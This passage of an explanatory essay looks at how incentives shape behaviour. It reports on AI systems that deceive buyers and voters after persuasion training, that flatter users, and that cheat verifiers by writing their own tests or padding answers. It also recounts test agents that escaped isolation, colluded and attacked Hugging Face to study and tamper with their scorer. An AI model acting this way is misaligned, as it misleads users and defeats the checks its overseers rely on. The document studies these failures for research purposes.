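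Reinforcement learning can also produce purposeful behaviour without characters to draw on, as it did when networks learned chess and Go from random starting parameters. Marks and colleagues therefore think that much more post-training could weaken their account, although the account seemed to them to predict behaviour no worse during 2025, when such training grew substantially. They think it might fail first for systems trained on work unlike anything a human character does, such as interpreting data from industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once.

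## What rewards did and did not explain in experiments on language models

If a language model starts to lie after its developers reward it for making sales, the reward or something else in its training may be the cause. Experimenters test this by changing one thing at a time, such as the reward, the instructions or the examples, and comparing the resulting models.

### Rewarded for winning, instructed to be truthful

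El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each time, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all 20, using a short biography for each. El and Zou then trained the writing model to be more likely to produce the message the majority chose, and discarded the other. In the policy gradient formula, this is roughly a return of 1 for the winning message and 0 for the losing one. In a second version, called text feedback, the writing model also learned to predict what the simulated people had thought of both messages.

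In its prompts, the model had instructions to stay "true to the provided description" in the sales task, faithful to the biography in the campaign task, and faithful to the facts in the social media task. But the training depended only on the audience's reactions, so a false claim counted against the model only if it put the audience off.

The researchers tested the trained models on new products, candidates and articles. GPT-4o checked each message for particular faults, and its verdicts matched human labels on 88 of 100 sample messages. The table shows how each model trained with text feedback did against the same model before training. Two equally persuasive models would each win 50 per cent of the time.

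| Model and task | Wins after training (%) | Fault | Faulty messages before (%) | Faulty messages after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Llama, sales | 55.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0 | Disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| Llama, elections | 54.9 | Disinformation | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5 | Disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 |
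| Llama, social media | 52.4 | Disinformation | 7.78 | 5.53 |

In five of the six rows, the trained model won more than half the time and also produced more faulty messages. The exception is Llama's social media posts, which won more often after training but had a lower rate of disinformation. Populist language in the speeches also rose, from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama.

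The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary sets a 6.3 per cent increase in sales beside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different versions of Llama. The version that learned only from the audience's choices increased sales by 6.3 per cent, and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent. The 14 per cent rise came from the version that also learned from text feedback, and it means about 3 more misleading pitches in every 1,000. The summary's election figures likewise combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

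Even the rise of 3 in 1,000 is uncertain. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of those checks the rate was 2.54 per cent both before and after training, so the whole rise comes from the remaining check. The result for Qwen's social media posts is much firmer, since in all three checks the rate of disinformation was below 1.8 per cent before training and above 4.6 per cent afterwards.

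"Disinformation" here means any number or quantitative claim that does not appear in the source text. In one post written after training, the model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 in the source article to 80. But the check would also have flagged a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere.

If deception helped the models win, it was a sought side effect. Going by GPT-4o's checks, though, deception cannot explain much of Llama's success in sales. Llama's pitches won 55.9% of the time, 5.9 points more than half, while the share that misrepresented the product grew by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain defeat into a certain win, that would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. By the same calculation, disinformation could account for at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points that Qwen gained on social media. Finding out whether the false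 claims helped at all would require removing them from otherwise identical messages and asking the audience again.

Some of the change may come from the training itself, regardless of what it rewarded. When Qwen learned only from the audience's choices, it won just 50.08 per cent of its sales contests, but its rate of misrepresentation still rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much the rate rises when the audience's choices play no part. Every model also received an instruction to be truthful, both before and after training. The instruction did not prevent the rise in faults, but how much it helped is unknown because there was no comparison group without it.

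El and Zou then repeated the experiment with a different audience, giving each simulated person only an age, sex, level of education, income, and a home in the city or the country. The models again won more often. Misrepresentation and populism also rose again, misrepresentation by an average of 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent. On average, disinformation in speeches did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, which had risen with the first audience, fell by about 6 per cent. Some side effects of rewarding the models for winning therefore changed with the audience, much as the news site's incentives depended on how its readers responded.

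El and Zou showed pairs of sales pitches to 38 real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56 per cent). Training on simulated buyers can therefore make a pitch more persuasive to real people. The result does not show that misleading claims persuaded them, and El and Zou note that real users may know enough to penalise fabrications.

### A reward from users' ratings

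In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 3 points higher on users' ratings. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, the flattering answer scores 1 point lower overall ($-1.6+0.6$). If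 the weights are equal, it scores half a point higher ($-1+1.5$). OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Someone who knew about the new signal could reasonably have predicted more flattery, and OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. But none of its tests before release measured sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both measured what users liked.

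OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much the ratings contributed. The same update changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. To isolate the effect of the ratings, the company would have to train the same model without them and compare the two. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated user approval led a model to manipulate people. This result makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible but cannot establish what happened to GPT-4o.

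### When cheating and solving earn the same reward

For tasks such as programming, developers can avoid relying on approval by having a program, called a *verifier*, check the answers. Verifiers can leave things out too, and researchers have built tasks with deliberate gaps to study what models learn from them. *SimHack* (2026) uses programming problems with the reward

$$r=0.5\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{compiles}]+3\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{passes the real tests or a loophole check}],$$

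where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In one version, the prompt tells the model that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution, but doesn't show that function. The model can write its own run_tests(), and the loophole check then runs whatever the model wrote. The researchers also run the real tests separately, so they can tell a working solution from a cheat even though the reward can't.

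A working solution and a successful cheat both earn 3.5 points, so the model gains nothing by cheating on a problem it always solves. On a harder problem, a model whose code always compiles but works only one time in five earns an average of $0.5+3\times0.2=1.1$ points by trying honestly, compared with 3.5 for a successful cheat. The incentive to cheat therefore depends on the model's ability as well as on the reward. Predicting whether the model will learn to cheat also requires knowing whether it ever tries cheating.

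Such experiments are harder to interpret because the language model may already have been pretrained on text about tricks like this one, so the reward may only make it use a familiar trick more often. A model pretrained without such text might not find the trick in the same number of steps. The researchers also put the loophole there on purpose, so the rate of cheating in such a task is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary training.

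Cheating can be impossible to detect from the training data. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies this kind of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and shows that a rising reward can hide a growing share of cheats. It also proves that a monitor that uses only the training record cannot always tell cheats from correct answers. Suppose a verifier accepts two different answers, A and B, one correct and the other a cheat. The prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients would be identical whichever one was the cheat. The monitor would therefore give the same result in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

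The proof assumes that the record contains no information about correctness except the verifier's verdicts. The separate tests in *SimHack* provide other information about correctness, and so can a person who reads the code. OpenAI's expert testers also had information that the user ratings lacked, but the company gave it too little weight.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares flawed verifiers with an exact one that scores every answer correctly. The task requires a model to explain a decision by citing the features that determined it. The starting model had a true score of 0.731. After 150 training steps against the exact verifier, two runs reached 0.838 and 0.905 on cases not in the training data. The researchers then trained the same starting model against verifiers with four kinds of gap. Three of the gaps led to failures that the flawed scores did not show, and the fourth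 did no harm.

One of these verifiers checked whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Adding a feature to a sufficient list never makes it insufficient, so the model learned to pad its lists. In one explanation it cited eight features, although only three mattered. The word count stayed normal, so anyone watching for unusually long explanations would have missed the padding. The padding is a sought side effect that a careful designer might have predicted from the verifier alone.

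Another verifier rewarded only the outcome, and 137 of the 150 training steps gave the model nothing to learn from, probably because the answers in each batch earned the same reward and there was no basis for favouring any of them. The incentive to reach the right outcome had almost no effect on the model, whose true score ended at 0.714, about where it started.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

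A model can also learn different things from the same answers, depending on what the prompt asked for. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method based on this, in which the training prompt explicitly requests the behaviour that the developers want the model to avoid later.

A model trained in the ordinary way on code that passes the given test cases but fails on everything else may learn to cheat. Inoculation keeps the same examples but changes each prompt to ask for code that works only on the given test cases. The model is then less likely to cheat when a user later asks for normal code. Wichers and colleagues report that the method reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings without a substantial loss of the desired abilities. A second paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that bringing out a trait in training can suppress it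 afterwards.

Wichers and colleagues also found that a prompt inoculates better the more strongly it brings out the bad behaviour before training. The gradient formula may explain why. In the simplest case, where a single parameter sets the probability $p$ of cheating, each example of cheating pushes the parameter by $1-p$. If the model cheats 5 per cent of the time under a prompt for normal code, the push is 0.95. If it cheats 90 per cent of the time under a prompt to cheat, the push is 0.1, so the same example changes the model about a tenth as much.

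The persona account suggests a related reason. In the previous section's example, the alarming headline was evidence of a cynical writer because a conscientious one would seldom have chosen it. If an editor had asked for an alarming headline, and both kinds of writer would have complied nine times in ten, the headline would not have been evidence of either kind, and the probability that the writer was cynical would have stayed at 5 per cent.

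Inoculation could be especially useful where training on a narrow fault leads to much wider misbehaviour that nobody rewarded, as happened with the models that learned to write insecure code. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), which the second *Inoculation Prompting* cites, reports a similar spread from cheating on harmless tasks. Another possible defence is to penalise the model for moving far from its starting behaviour. El and Zou cite a study by Kaczér and colleagues in which this penalty reduced the wider misbehaviour but also made the models perform worse.

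In 2025, Tan and colleagues tried inoculation on the insecure code. They put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples, and the model then showed less of the wider misbehaviour in standard tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated this training with GPT-4.1 and tested the model with different *system prompts*, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. It compared the inoculated model with the original GPT-4.1 and with a copy trained on secure code. The inoculated model still misbehaved under some system prompts, including a harmless one.

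The harmless prompt matters most, because a model that turns malicious after being told to be malicious may just be following the instruction. If inoculation only weakened what each example teaches, the model should behave well under any system prompt. The result suggests that the model also learned to misbehave in some contexts and not in others, so a developer who tests only the usual contexts could wrongly conclude that the problem has gone. The three-way comparison shows that some misbehaviour remained, but not how much inoculation had removed under the same prompts, because it has no model that learned from the insecure code without inoculation.

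Inoculation also requires the developer to name the unwanted behaviour in advance, which is harder for a side effect nobody has thought of than for a known way of cheating on tests.

### Agents that were wrong about their score

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed the agents' actions and written reasoning with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

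The test asked each agent to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and return a secret string as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given these tasks. METR judged that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. About 60 per cent mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. Greenblatt (2026), one of the reviewers, gives the same most common reason in a summary with the same title, and adds that the agents wanted this knowledge to trick the scorer or tamper with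 it.

The real score gave the agents no reason to do this. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret strings without completing the tasks, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those strings without checking how the agents had obtained them. But the agents had read the paper that described the test, and it led them to expect such a check.

An analyst who knew exactly how the scorer worked might have predicted cheating, but would have expected the agents to submit the strings and stop. Knowing what the agents believed would have helped, since an agent that expects a check has a reason to study it or get around it. The analyst would still have had little reason to single out Hugging Face. Some agents searched it without a clear idea of how it would help, hoping to find something useful to share.

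The agents' willingness to help one another is also hard to derive from the score. Several risked or ended their own attempts in order to gather information for the others. Some of them believed that they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose, but METR also found many agents that shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks. Others put their own task first, including one that abandoned an experiment after estimating that it had less than a 5 per cent chance of helping and perhaps a 20 per cent chance of doing damage.

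Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment, and this rarely stopped them. In one case, though, an agent asked the others whether it should email a real researcher to request access to some data. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first dropped the idea, even though nothing in the score penalised such an email.

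A test score does not normally change a model's parameters, so the agents' concern with it probably came from earlier training. They may have sought a high score for its own sake or had a strong habit of passing tests. METR's review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and the reviewers could not run new tests on the main model. AI programs sorted the agents' stated reasons, and the reviewers had no time to check the results carefully. The reasons an agent writes down while it works may also differ from what causes its actions. To find out whether the false belief about the scorer led to the attack, researchers would have to repeat the test in a properly isolated setting and tell half the agents how the scorer really worked.

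## How much of an outcome can be forecast from incentives

An analyst could have forecast cheating from OpenAI's scorer, but not the attack on Hugging Face. Forecasts are often only partly right because they contain several claims. Suppose a school starts paying teachers a bonus for their pupils' test marks. One observer predicts that marks will rise, and another predicts that they will rise by 5 points within two years because teachers will cut class discussion. The second forecast contains five claims, covering the variable, direction, amount, date and means. If each claim independently has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the whole forecast has about a 33 per cent chance of being right.

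### Work that nobody measures

The direction of an outcome looks like the easiest part to predict from incentives. The standard economic treatment, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), uses the dispute over teachers' bonuses tied to test scores as an example. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and clear writing so they could drill the tested skills.

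In the model, a teacher spends $t_1$ hours a week on tested skills and $t_2$ on untested ones. Her pay is a fixed wage plus $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance, which equals $t_1$ plus random error. She chooses the hours that make $\alpha t_1-C(t_1,t_2)$ as large as possible, where $C$ is the personal cost of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for people who enjoy working up to a point, so a teacher on a fixed wage still does something. For example, let

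$$C(t_1,t_2)=\tfrac12(t_1+t_2-10)^2.$$

On a fixed wage, the teacher works 10 hours and doesn't mind how she divides them, so if the school asks her to spend 5 on tested skills and 5 on untested ones, she will. With a bonus of $\alpha=2$, she works 12 hours and spends all of them on tested skills. Even a tiny bonus would end the untested work, because an hour takes the same effort on either task and only tested work earns the bonus.

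An employer who foresees this may do best to offer no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this result for builders. If the unmeasured part of a job is essential and competes with the measured part for the builder's attention, the best contract of this type pays a fixed wage, even when the builder doesn't mind risk. They suggest this is why home improvement contracts so rarely reward finishing on time.

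The prediction about untested work depends on the cost function. Suppose the teacher would naturally spend 5 hours on each task and finds it tiresome to depart from that:

$$C=\tfrac12(t_1-5)^2+\tfrac12(t_2-5)^2+k(t_1-5)(t_2-5).$$

Extra time on one task makes time on the other more tiring if $k$ is positive and less tiring if $k$ is negative, as when preparing a grammar drill gives her ideas for an essay lesson. With a bonus of 1.5, the hours are as follows.

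| $k$ | Tested skills | Untested skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 4 |
| 0 | 6.5 | 5 |
| −0.5 | 7 | 6 |

The bonus raises the time spent on tested skills in every row, but untested work can fall, stay the same or rise. The pay scheme is identical in all three cases, so an observer can't forecast the side effect without knowing how the two kinds of work interact. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise conclude that one has to know all of an agent's tasks before predicting how strong its incentives will be.

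Their evidence consists mostly of contracts that already existed. Fast-food companies such as McDonald's, for instance, ran some restaurants themselves and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. This fits the model, in which a salaried manager with a sales bonus might neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that belongs to somebody else. The explanation is plausible, but it was made after the facts were known. It also implies that sensible employers avoid bonuses where the distortion would be worst, so existing bonus schemes may make the problem look milder than it would be under a scheme introduced without considering the distortion.

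Vladasel, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Revenue Drift, Incentives, and Effort Allocation in Social Enterprises*, tested how bonuses shift effort in an online experiment. Participants acted as employees of a firm with both commercial and charitable aims, and used sliders to divide their effort between a task that earned money for themselves and one that earned money for a good cause. Without a bonus, many put all their effort into the good cause. A bonus for commercial work moved effort toward it, as the theory predicts. But classical models predict that employees will abandon the social task completely, whereas participants split their effort more evenly, whether the bonus was small or large. The models overestimated the shift, probably because many participants already cared about the cause.

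### A fine that made parents later

Sometimes a forecast based on payoffs gets even the direction wrong. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. After the researchers had counted late pick-ups for four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Late pick-ups rose at the centres that introduced the fine. Those centres dropped it after twelve weeks without explanation, and the counting continued for another four weeks.

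The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, but not trivial. A parking fine was 75 shekels, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week.

| Centres | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

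Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine was removed. A short trial could have misled the managers, because in the first week of the fine the six centres averaged only 6.5 late pick-ups, fewer than in the week before. The other four centres also had few late pick-ups that week. Over the next three weeks, the six centres' average rose to 11.3, 14.2 and then 17.2.

Based on payoffs alone, we would expect the fine to reduce lateness, not increase it. The fine adds 10 shekels to the cost of being late and changes nothing else that a parent gains or loses. Parents who used to arrive on time have no new reason to be late, and some who used to be late should now hurry.

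One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract did not cover lateness, so they had to guess how the centre might respond if they often came late. Suppose a mother values an extra half hour at 15 shekels, but thinks each late arrival carries a 2 per cent chance that the centre will expel her child, which would cost her 1,000 shekels. The expected cost is 20 shekels, so she comes on time. She then infers from the notice that a fine of 10 shekels is the worst the centre will do, and starts to come late. When the fine ends, she still believes the manager is lenient, so she keeps coming late. This explanation also fits the gradual rise in lateness, since parents could have been testing how the centre would react. Gneezy and Rustichini show that this pattern is consistent with an equilibrium among entirely selfish parents and owners,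 and add that the game may have several equilibria.

The other explanation is about social norms. Before the fine, parents may have regarded the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they should not exploit. Once it had a price, they could buy as much as they liked without guilt. This doesn't explain why lateness stayed high when the price went back to zero, so Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They concede that using three norms to explain three facts is unattractive. To support the explanation, they cite their own experiment with a 50-question intelligence test. All the participants received 60 shekels, and those promised an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered no extra money.

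The data cannot separate the two accounts. Researchers could try to do so by assuring parents, before introducing the fine, that the centre will never expel a child for lateness. If the information account is right, parents would then learn nothing from the fine, and it should reduce lateness. If the norm account is right, lateness should still rise.

If the information account is right, an observer could have forecast the rise in lateness from payoffs, but only by knowing what parents feared. Neither account implies that fines always backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini expect a large enough fine to reduce lateness, and mention that many American centres announce a large charge at the start of the year that grows with the length of the delay. So the direction of the effect probably depends on the size of the fine and on whether parents learn of it in their first contract or halfway through the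 year.

The blog post *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who found the experiment hard to believe and complains that behavioural economists accept "sexy" findings too uncritically. Some retellings have also changed the facts. In one that Rubinstein quotes, the centre charges for each minute. The real fine was flat, so a parent who was already eleven minutes late could be another fifteen minutes late at no extra charge.

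*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) describes a follow-up in ten centres, with changes that Rubinstein had suggested. Lateness rose again in the six centres that introduced a fine, and this time it was significantly higher still after the centres removed the fine. The increase was greatest among families who had been late most often at the start. However, the note is short and inconsistent about whether the fine began in the fourth or fifth week.

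In a 2020 online survey, by contrast, people who read a description of the day-care situation said that a fine would make them more punctual, and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. A parallel survey about reporting income for tax found the same pattern. People may misjudge what they would actually do, however. Teixeira (2024), in *Fines vs. Fees*, had people decide how much money to take from another participant, and compared two penalties of equal value. A fee paid before taking the money reduced the total taken, while a fine paid afterwards had no significant overall effect. A forecast from payoffs alone would have missed this difference. The result also fits poorly with a simple version of the norm account, because the penalty that looked more like a price deterred people more.

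The rise in Haifa seems real, given that it happened twice, but it would be rash to expect the same from every small fine.

### How far and how soon

Forecasting the size of an effect usually requires measurements of the effect itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an unusually exact example. A *reward model* is a program that learns from comparisons between answers to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers use its predictions as the score for training a language model. In this experiment, one large reward model stood in for people and supplied the true reward. Smaller reward models learned from comparisons it had labelled and supplied the score.

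The researchers then optimised a language model's answers against the score, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n* sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured how far the resulting behaviour had moved from the starting behaviour by $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the same measure of distance as in Goldilocks' Law. For best-of-n it has a simple form, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. The true reward, counted from its starting level, closely followed

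$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ reflects how much the early optimisation helps, and $\beta$ how quickly the score's errors catch up with it.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where its slope, $\alpha-2\beta d$, is zero. At that point the true reward has risen by $\alpha^2/4\beta$. At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, the peak is at $d=2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers.

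Nobody can work out $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the score alone, because they describe how the score relates to the true reward. Someone has to measure the true reward over part of the curve, or for similar reward models, and then extrapolate. Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, which makes extrapolation possible. But a small error in a coefficient can move the predicted peak a long way. If $\beta$ in the example were 0.15 instead of 0.2, the peak would come at about 180,000 answers instead of 1,400. A developer who stopped at 1,400 would still lose only about 6 per cent of the possible gain, because the curve is fairly flat near its top. So a forecast of when the harm starts can be far off and still be good enough for deciding when to stop.

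Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt found less orderly behaviour the same year in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, the study behind the five cases of reward hacking in nine settings. They gave agents flawed scores and varied the agents' capability, for instance by using larger networks. In some settings, the true reward fell abruptly once the agents passed a certain level of capability, a drop that could not have been predicted by extending the curve for weaker agents. In one simulation of cars joining a motorway, the stated goal was short journeys but the score was average speed. More capable agents learned to hold cars back on the slip road, which kept the motorway fast while the drivers behind them waited.

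A system's behaviour can change suddenly when a steady gain in ability makes it switch strategies. In the *SimHack* example, a model that could solve a hard problem one time in five averaged 1.1 points by trying honestly. Under the same reward, a cheat that works with probability $c$ scores $0.5+3c$ on average. If further training raises $c$ from 0.19 to 0.21, a model that always picks the strategy with the higher average score goes from solving a fifth of the problems to solving none. Its average score rises only from 1.10 to 1.13, so the chart most engineers watch would show nothing unusual. A model that mixes strategies would change more gradually. Averaging over many kinds of question, as Gao and colleagues do, can also smooth out sudden changes in each kind.

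The models in both 2022 studies were small by today's standards, so their coefficients and thresholds can't be applied to current systems. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) gives another reason for caution about predicting the size of an effect, since the gaps in three of its four flawed verifiers did damage and the gap in the fourth did none.

### Routes that were not on the list

The direction of an outcome is usually easier to forecast than the means by which people produce it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a teacher with a bonus can only move hours from one kind of teaching to another. But they also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 tried to improve her own performance rating by giving her geography classes the answers to questions in a statewide test. Giving out the answers would raise her pupils' marks, as the model predicts, but the model has no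 variable for it.

A more capable optimiser makes such surprises more likely because it searches more possibilities. Suppose a forecaster lists every way she can think of to raise a score, and one in a thousand of the many ways she missed beats her best entry. A system that tries 10 of the missed ways at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one that beats it. With 1,000 tries the chance is 63 per cent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 per cent. A skilled system does better than random trial because it can work out where to look. It also keeps only the ways that score well, so the unlisted ones that appear in its behaviour are mostly effective.

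Designers often respond by forbidding every route on the list. This may prevent a lot of harm, but whatever the system then does to raise its score must be something the list left out. The forecaster can be confident that the score will rise but has little idea how, much as someone watching a grandmaster play a beginner can be confident who will win but has little idea which moves will be played.

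Greater ability can make some outcomes easier to forecast. A competent system can be relied on to get a high score if it aims for one, whereas a clumsy system may not respond to an incentive, or may respond by accident. So as systems improve, their scores may become easier to predict and their methods harder to predict.

### When the score is exactly what the user wants

The forecasting errors described so far came from scores that left something out, or from people who reacted to more than the payoffs. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, reports a forecast that failed even though the score included the user's own priorities. Missing a case of pneumonia is far worse than raising a false alarm, so developers often train a network on a loss that gives the disease extra weight, in this case 99 to 1. One would expect training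 on this weighted loss to produce the network that performs best on it.

The researchers compared it with a network that they trained on the ordinary, unweighted loss and corrected afterwards. If the second network gives a probability $q$ of pneumonia, the correction changes it to

$$\frac{99q}{99q+(1-q)},$$

so that 10 per cent becomes about 92 per cent. They judged both networks by the weighted loss on new X-rays. Over five runs, the network trained with the weights had an average loss of 0.805, and the one corrected afterwards had 0.749, where lower is better. The second method also won on average in every other version of the test, including one with photographs of cats and maple trees. It made less difference to the final diagnoses, and for two of the other chest conditions it made none on average.

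Autor and colleagues explain this by noting that a loss rewards a network both for choosing the right answer given the information it has and for learning to tell the images apart. The weights get the choice right but can reduce the reward for learning. Suppose half of a group of X-rays show pneumonia, and a network could learn to split the group into two equal piles, one with a 20 per cent rate of disease and the other with 80 per cent. With equal weights that add up to 1, learning the split reduces the expected loss by about 0.096. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, it reduces the loss by only about 0.004, because the network should still report a high probability for both piles. The gradient for learning to separate the images is therefore much weaker.

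At some extreme probabilities the comparison reverses, so the theory alone isn't enough to predict which method will do better in a particular hospital. Autor and colleagues considered another explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise, but found that an unweighted network without the correction did much worse than the weighted one on the weighted loss.

The two losses lead real networks to stop in different places, well short of learning everything. This difference can't be predicted from where the score is highest alone, because a network that learned everything would do equally well under either method.

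### What past behaviour leaves open

A forecaster could perhaps ignore the incentives and extrapolate from a system's past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an ideal observer could learn this way. Their assumptions favour the observer. The system has an internal causal model of the world and always picks the action it expects to be best. Its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the setting where it was trained, and the observer has unlimited data from that setting.

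In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In training, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment B helps all of these patients and treatment A helps half of them. A hospital then wants to use the AI for people who also take a second drug, which gives everybody good blood pressure. The training data don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were good, so the data don't show what the AI believes about this either.

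Under treatment B, the AI might expect anywhere from 40 per cent of patients to benefit (if none of the unknown group do) to 100 per cent (if all of them do). Under treatment A, the range is 20 to 80 per cent. Of two AIs that behaved identically in training, one could believe that B is better by 80 percentage points and the other that A is better by 40, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

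Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition for excluding an action. When the observer has no other information about the patient, it comes down to comparing the ends of these ranges. Let $P_d(z)$ be the share of training cases in which the variable already had its new value $z$ under action $d$, and let $E_d[Y\mid z]$ be the average benefit in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. The observer can be sure that the AI will not choose $d$ if some other action $d^*$ satisfies

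$$P_{d^*}(z)\,E_{d^*}[Y\mid z]\;>\;P_d(z)\,E_d[Y\mid z]+1-P_d(z).$$

The left side is the worst the AI could expect of $d^*$, and the right side is the best it could expect of $d$. If 90 per cent of the training patients had had good blood pressure, B would be worth at least 90 per cent and A at most 55 per cent, so the observer could exclude A. Predictions are therefore safest where the new setting resembles what was common in training. Data from several settings narrow the ranges further.

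Forecasts are weaker in two other cases. If the AI learns that something about its patients has changed but the nature of the change is unspecified, no amount of past behaviour rules out any action. If the AI has adopted its own notion of health in place of the one in the records, the ranges widen. For example, if the two notions agree in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the records show a benefit, the AI could prefer A by as much as 64 points instead of 40. Without any assumption about how the two notions are related, the bound rules nothing out.

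These worst-case results count every causal model that fits the data, including far-fetched ones. A forecaster who is content with probabilities can often do much better. Someone who knows some pharmacology would dismiss the idea that a treatment helps every patient whose blood pressure is naturally good and no patient whose blood pressure is good because of a drug. The theorems show that such knowledge must come from a source other than the record of behaviour. Bellot and colleagues find, for instance, that the bounds are tighter when certain variables are known to have no hidden common causes.

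### What else a forecaster needs

Suppose the owner of the news site decides to score her program on minutes spent reading instead of clicks. She can predict from the new incentive that reading time will probably go up. To predict more than that, she needs a causal model of what makes a visit longer. An absorbing investigation would lengthen a visit, and so would a page with the answer to its headline buried at the bottom. She needs the same model to foresee incidental side effects, such as commuters missing their stops.

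She also has to know how the program learns. If each headline gets credit only for the visit it starts, training does little to favour leaving a story unfinished until tomorrow. If training counts the whole month, or if she keeps whichever of several versions did best over a month, unfinished stories become more likely.

A program's abilities limit the ways it can raise its score. A program that only ranks stories can't write a cliffhanger, but a language model that drafts them can, and it may also learn that a confusing layout keeps people on the page. A forecaster should also look at what the program tends to do before any training on the new score. Two equally capable language models may differ in how often they exaggerate, and training has fewer chances to reward a habit that is rare at the start. The wording of the training prompts can also affect the outcome, as the inoculation prompting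 experiments showed.

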